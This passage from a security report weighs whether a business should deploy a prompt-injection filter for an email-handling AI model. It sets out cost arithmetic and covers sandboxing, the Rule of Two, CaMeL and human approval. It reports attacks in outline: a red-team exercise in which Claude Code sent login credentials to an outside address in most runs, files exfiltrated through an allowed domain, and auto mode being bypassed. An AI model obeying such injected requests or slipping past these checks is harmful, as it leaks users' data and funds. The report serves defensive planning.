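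An attacker might send a thousand obvious injections to keep the reviewers busy. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 33 hours, and a tired reviewer might approve the one flagged email that matters. The injections could also distort the filter's later training if the operator reuses flagged emails as examples. For this reason, Pal and colleagues limit how many examples they take from any one source.

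## Whether a firewall is worth deploying

A filter is worth deploying if the losses it prevents exceed its total cost, including the cost of false alarms. The wholesaler can estimate this without knowing exactly how many attacks it faces.

### The sum for an email assistant

Over a month, the wholesaler should deploy the filter if

*N* × *s* × *b* × *L* > *C* + *F* + *R*.

*N* is the number of attacks that arrive, *s* is the chance that each would succeed without the filter, *b* is the share of those successful attacks that the filter would stop, and *L* is the average loss per successful attack. *C* is the cost of running the filter, and *F* is the cost of its false alarms. *R* is the cost of any extra risk the wholesaler takes because it has a filter, such as letting the assistant make larger payments.

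Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the assistant handles a million items a month, 100 of which contain an injection. If the assistant would follow 5% of the injections and each success costs $2,000, the wholesaler would lose $10,000 a month on average. A filter that stops 90% of the successful attacks would prevent $9,000 of that loss. If the filter costs $200 a month to run and raises 1,000 false alarms that cost $1 each to review, the total cost is $1,200 and the net saving is $7,800. With 10,000 false alarms, the total cost is $10,200 and the filter loses $1,200 a month.

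The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time and leaves *R* at zero.

| Change from the example | Loss avoided | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9,000 | $1,200 | $7,800 |
| 10,000 false alarms | $9,000 | $10,200 | −$1,200 |
| 10,000 false alarms and $20,000 per loss | $90,000 | $10,200 | $79,800 |
| Filter stops 50% of successful attacks | $5,000 | $1,200 | $3,800 |
| Filter stops 10% of successful attacks | $1,000 | $1,200 | −$200 |
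| Assistant follows 0.5% of injections | $900 | $1,200 | −$300 |

In the original example, the filter breaks even by stopping 12% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It could therefore be worth buying even if it falls far short of a vendor's promised 90%. Blocking an email that the assistant would have ignored doesn't count toward the 12%, because it prevents no loss.

The last row shows that a filter can cost more than it saves when the main model resists injections better. Some recent models follow fewer than 1% of single injections in their developers' tests. For a business using one of these models, a filter would pay for itself only if the business faced larger losses or more persistent attackers.

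The number of attacks is the hardest figure to estimate, since surveys of public web pages are a poor guide to what reaches a company's mailbox. The wholesaler can instead calculate how many attacks would justify the filter. An attack costs it $100 on average without the filter and $10 with it, so the filter saves $90 per attack and covers the $1,200 if there are about 14 attacks a month.

### One attacker and a ruinous loss

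The average saving is a poor guide when a single loss could close the business. Suppose the assistant can pay any amount to any account, the wholesaler has $2 million in the bank, and one skilled attacker tries to steal all of it. Suppose also that a filter cuts the attacker's chance of success from 100% to 90%, which is roughly what most of the filters achieved in Nasr's tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The filter would save $200,000 on average, far more than it costs, but the wholesaler would still have a 90% chance of losing the full $2 million.

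The rule therefore still favours buying the filter, although the wholesaler would very probably go bankrupt even with it. The rule only compares the assistant with and without a filter, so it can't show whether either version is safe enough to use.

The assistant's permissions matter much more here. If the payment code accepts only approved suppliers' accounts and limits the daily total to $5,000, even an attacker who completely controls the assistant can't send the $2 million anywhere. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst thing an agent can do without independent approval. These limits reduce it from the whole bank balance to $5,000 a day in mistaken payments to real suppliers, which the wholesaler could probably recover.

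David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends judging the danger as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after its safeguards, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. This strict advice suits a business that couldn't survive one failure. Filters make attacks less likely to succeed, but no one has shown that they can reduce the chance to nearly zero against a skilled attacker.

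A filter may also have nothing unusual to detect. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included a request to send login credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Since the request came from the real user, a classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes would have found no mismatch. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the transfer.

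Those limits can have gaps too. Another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service to work. Security researchers got Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service, even though the sandbox worked as designed. The wholesaler's list of approved accounts would fail in a similar way if a fraudster persuaded someone to add an account.

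### Whether 95% is a failing grade

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is deeply suspicious of vendors that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". He made the same argument about 99% in 2022. He advises never combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out in one agent. He lists data-theft flaws in more than a dozen products and reports that vendors almost always fixed them by blocking the way data could be sent out. This supports his view that limiting what an agent can do is a more dependable way to fix a real leak than trying to recognise every attack.

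Web developers can demand more than 95% because they have a complete and easy fix for SQL injection. Nobody has a comparable fix for prompt injection in an assistant that has to act on strangers' emails, so the wholesaler's realistic alternatives are a less useful assistant or none. Willison's argument is a good reason not to rely on a filter to prevent a ruinous loss, but it doesn't show that stopping less skilled attackers has no value. Removing one of his three capabilities also wouldn't prevent every theft, because an assistant can pay a fraudulent invoice without access to private data.

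*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al.) calls detectors "useful—but limited", arguing that they are fairly easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. This support for filters is credible because it comes from researchers who defeated all four they tested. But the main model may already ignore most crude attacks, in which case blocking them adds little.

Anthropic argues for inspecting tool results before the agent reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks. Once an injection has caused an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request, so there may be nothing to detect afterwards. This argument is strongest for products that need broad access to be useful and can't rely entirely on a sandbox. Anthropic also says that model-based protection isn't enough on its own.

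Anthropic sells Claude Code, and a filter that needs fewer human approvals makes the product more attractive, so Anthropic's favourable results need independent confirmation. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The comparison covered agents' mistakes as well as attacks. Companies have less reason to exaggerate their products' weaknesses, so their warnings deserve more trust than their success rates. For example, OpenAI also sells agents, but it says that checks by a reviewing model should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

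Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he wanted independent confirmation of its perfect score against injections. After Rehberger got past auto mode, Willison agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't strictly prompt injection, because Claude hadn't followed malicious instructions from the website. A filter that looks only for injected instructions could miss such an attack.

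### How a filter can make things worse

The wholesaler might trust the filter enough to let the assistant do more. Suppose it raises the payment limit so that each successful attack costs $20,000 instead of $2,000. If the filter stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, an average of half an attack a month still works, and the wholesaler loses $10,000 a month. It lost the same amount before it bought the filter, and it now pays another $1,200 to run the filter and review its alarms.

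Greater autonomy is part of what vendors sell. Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work unattended for longer, and that business users who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. The extra work may be worth the extra exposure, but that exposure should be counted when deciding whether to deploy a filter. There seems to be no published study of how much companies expand an agent's permissions after they buy a filter, so nobody knows how often the added exposure cancels the filter's benefit.

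But people also weaken controls when they have no filter. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A filter that rarely interrupts could give these users a check where they now have none. OpenAI similarly says that security measures that get in the way of ordinary work can push employees towards less controlled tools.

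A filter may also use money that would do more good elsewhere. In the original example, suppose a list of approved accounts would prevent four fifths of the losses and take a programmer two days to build. If the wholesaler builds the list first, its remaining losses are $2,000 a month. The filter would prevent $1,800 of them at a cost of $1,200, so it would still be worth having, but its net benefit would fall from $7,800 a month to $600. If the wholesaler has time for only one project this month, it should build the list.

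The objection is weaker when the filter comes with a product at no extra charge, as auto mode now does for many users, but someone still has to deal with the false alarms.

### Giving up one capability

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's argument and lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating with the outside world. Until filters can reliably detect injections, an agent should have at most two of these in a session unless a person or some other dependable check supervises it. Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. The wholesaler could apply it like this:

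| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What the wholesaler loses | What a filter could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads email only from trusted senders | Automatic handling of new suppliers' email | A check in case someone takes over a trusted account |
| Sensitive access | It answers general enquiries without access to the accounts or old email | Invoice payments and answers about orders | Fewer misleading replies |
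| Outside effects | It drafts replies and payments for a person to approve | Speed and staff time | A warning beside suspicious drafts |

An agent can change its permissions partway through a session. Meta's example is an agent that first searches the internet without access to private data, then permanently disables its outside communication before opening internal systems. This might suit a report that combines market prices with the wholesaler's confidential sales figures. It wouldn't help with a supplier's email that needs a reply, because the assistant would have to communicate outside the company again after reading its records.

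The rule aims to prevent the worst outcomes. Meta acknowledges that an injection can still put false information into an answer, and that someone may approve a harmful action without reviewing it. It also says that some background tasks don't fit the rule, since asking a person would interrupt them or wouldn't work. Meta hopes that checks such as LlamaFirewall can eventually replace a person in supervising agents on these tasks. Filters would have to do much better against skilled attackers before a business could use one to approve a combination of capabilities that the rule otherwise forbids.

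OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing network requests. Malicious text can still reach the model and distort its answer, but the limits leave fewer ways to get private data out. Willison likes this approach because it doesn't depend on another model's judgement. He quotes OpenAI's security chief saying that the mode isn't for everyone and makes ChatGPT less capable. A filter could still help in Lockdown Mode by removing some of the text that would distort an answer.

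### Keeping the planner away from the email

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six ways to limit how far untrusted text can control an agent. In the action-selector pattern, the model translates the user's request into one or more predefined tool calls but never sees the results. An injected email therefore can't influence the model, but the model can't answer email either. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted. The white paragraph then can't add a payment, but it may still change the account number for a payment already in the plan.

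CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is also meant to protect the details of a tool call. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a privileged model writes a short program to carry out the employee's request. The program might find the supplier's latest email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A separate, quarantined model with no tools reads the email and does the extraction. Conventional software called an interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against policies written in code.

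At the wholesaler, the interpreter would record that the attacker's account number came from an outside email. A policy could then refuse the payment unless the account was on the approved list. The policy would give the same result even if the attacker completely fooled the quarantined model.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this kind of two-model design formally and finds that an injection can't add a tool call and can only make the quarantined model's answers wrong. Wrong answers can still be dangerous. Without the records of where values came from, the quarantined model could copy confidential notes into a reply the program was going to send anyway. Even with the records, the program could leak something about the notes if it chooses between two actions based on an untrusted answer, because the choice itself can reveal information.

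CaMeL's protection also depends on its policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With policies on, none of the attacks succeeded, but the system completed far fewer tasks. The paper also points out a payment case that CaMeL isn't designed to stop, in which the document itself supplies the payment details. If the wholesaler asks its assistant to pay whatever an invoice says, separating the models doesn't prevent the assistant from paying a fraudulent one.

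Reports of CaMeL's usefulness differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), it stopped every attack but completed only 30% of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack. In *ActGuard* (2026), it completed no tasks under attack on another benchmark and took 212 seconds per task. *AgentSys* and *ActGuard* both propose rival defences, and *AgentSys* used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model that may have written poor programs. CaMeL also needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit these formats. A fair test has to add them, which takes a modest amount of work once for each set of tools.

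The extra computation can be substantial. *CapLite* (2026), another rival, measured an average of 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL and 28,000 for an agent without a defence. But only 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, a far lower rate than any small classifier has achieved against an adaptive attacker, although the classifiers faced different attacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that defences which restrict an agent's actions used up to three times the usual computation. Methods that added almost no computation, such as marking where untrusted text begins and ends, provided little protection.

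Simplified versions of CaMeL may not keep its benefits. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a check on shell commands that used CaMeL's idea of basing permissions only on the user's request, and attack success hardly changed. The test didn't include the full system, so it is better evidence against this shortcut than against CaMeL. An employee of a security company wrote in SC Media in 2026 that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL. A business without its own developers would probably have to wait until one does.

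A filter can still help a CaMeL system by removing instructions that would make the quarantined model report a wrong amount or a false answer. It would help less than it does with an ordinary agent, because CaMeL would already prevent many successful injections from leading to a harmful action.

### Asking a person

Human approval is simple to add, and it can stop a bad payment even when both the assistant and the guard are fooled. It works badly when people are asked for approval constantly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about how to do the work, not whether it is safe, but the difference still suggests that people consider a whole plan more carefully than each command in a long series.

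The wholesaler could therefore show an employee the day's proposed payments in one list, with payments to new or changed accounts at the top. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect and destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. For example, an employee can judge "Pay $4,800 to an account first seen today" more easily than "Use the banking tool".

Checking 500 payments a month at two minutes each takes about 17 hours, roughly half the time needed to review 1,000 false alarms from a filter. A company with few payments may do better to check them all and use the filter only to log suspicious emails. If there are thousands of payments, a filter could select the ones that need the most careful look, while a code rule sends every new account to a person regardless of the filter's output.

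### Setting up the filter

If the wholesaler deploys a guard, it should give the guard the employee's request, unless the guard is a small classifier that wasn't trained to use one. The guard should have no tools, and the software should accept only a fixed set of answers from it, so that an email can at worst cause a wrong verdict.

Code should check each action as close as possible to where it takes effect. The payment service can enforce the account list and spending limit even if an attacker controls the assistant and everything around it. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a subscription about to expire and tries to renew it. Those limits wouldn't stop the renewal, because the vendor and the amount are both permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to make a new contract. A guard model might flag the renewal as outside invoice processing and refer it to a person.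 Where the company can define the allowed tasks in advance, code should require approval for anything else.

The wholesaler should also limit repeated attempts, since even a small chance of success per email adds up. After several suspicious emails or failed payment requests, the software can disable the assistant's payment tool and send the remaining mail to an employee. It should count attempts across senders, since an attacker can change addresses, and it shouldn't reveal the filter's score or its reason for blocking something. These limits won't stop an attacker who practises on a private copy and sends only the email that works.

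The filter can block an action or send it for review, but a "safe" verdict should never give the assistant more access than it would have without a filter. Then a filter that misses an attack leaves the wholesaler no worse off than having no filter. The same applies when one agent summarises an email for another. Anthropic warns that a system may trust the summary more than the original because an internal agent wrote it, even though the attacker's text may have influenced the summary.

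Before relying on the filter, the wholesaler should have someone try to get past the combination of guard, assistant and code checks it plans to use. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try. The tester should know how the system works, see the results of failed attempts, and keep revising the attack.

The wholesaler should repeat the test whenever the guard, the main model or the assistant's tools change, and run it both with and without the guard. If a new main model resists almost every attack on its own, the guard may no longer prevent enough losses to justify reviewing its false alarms.
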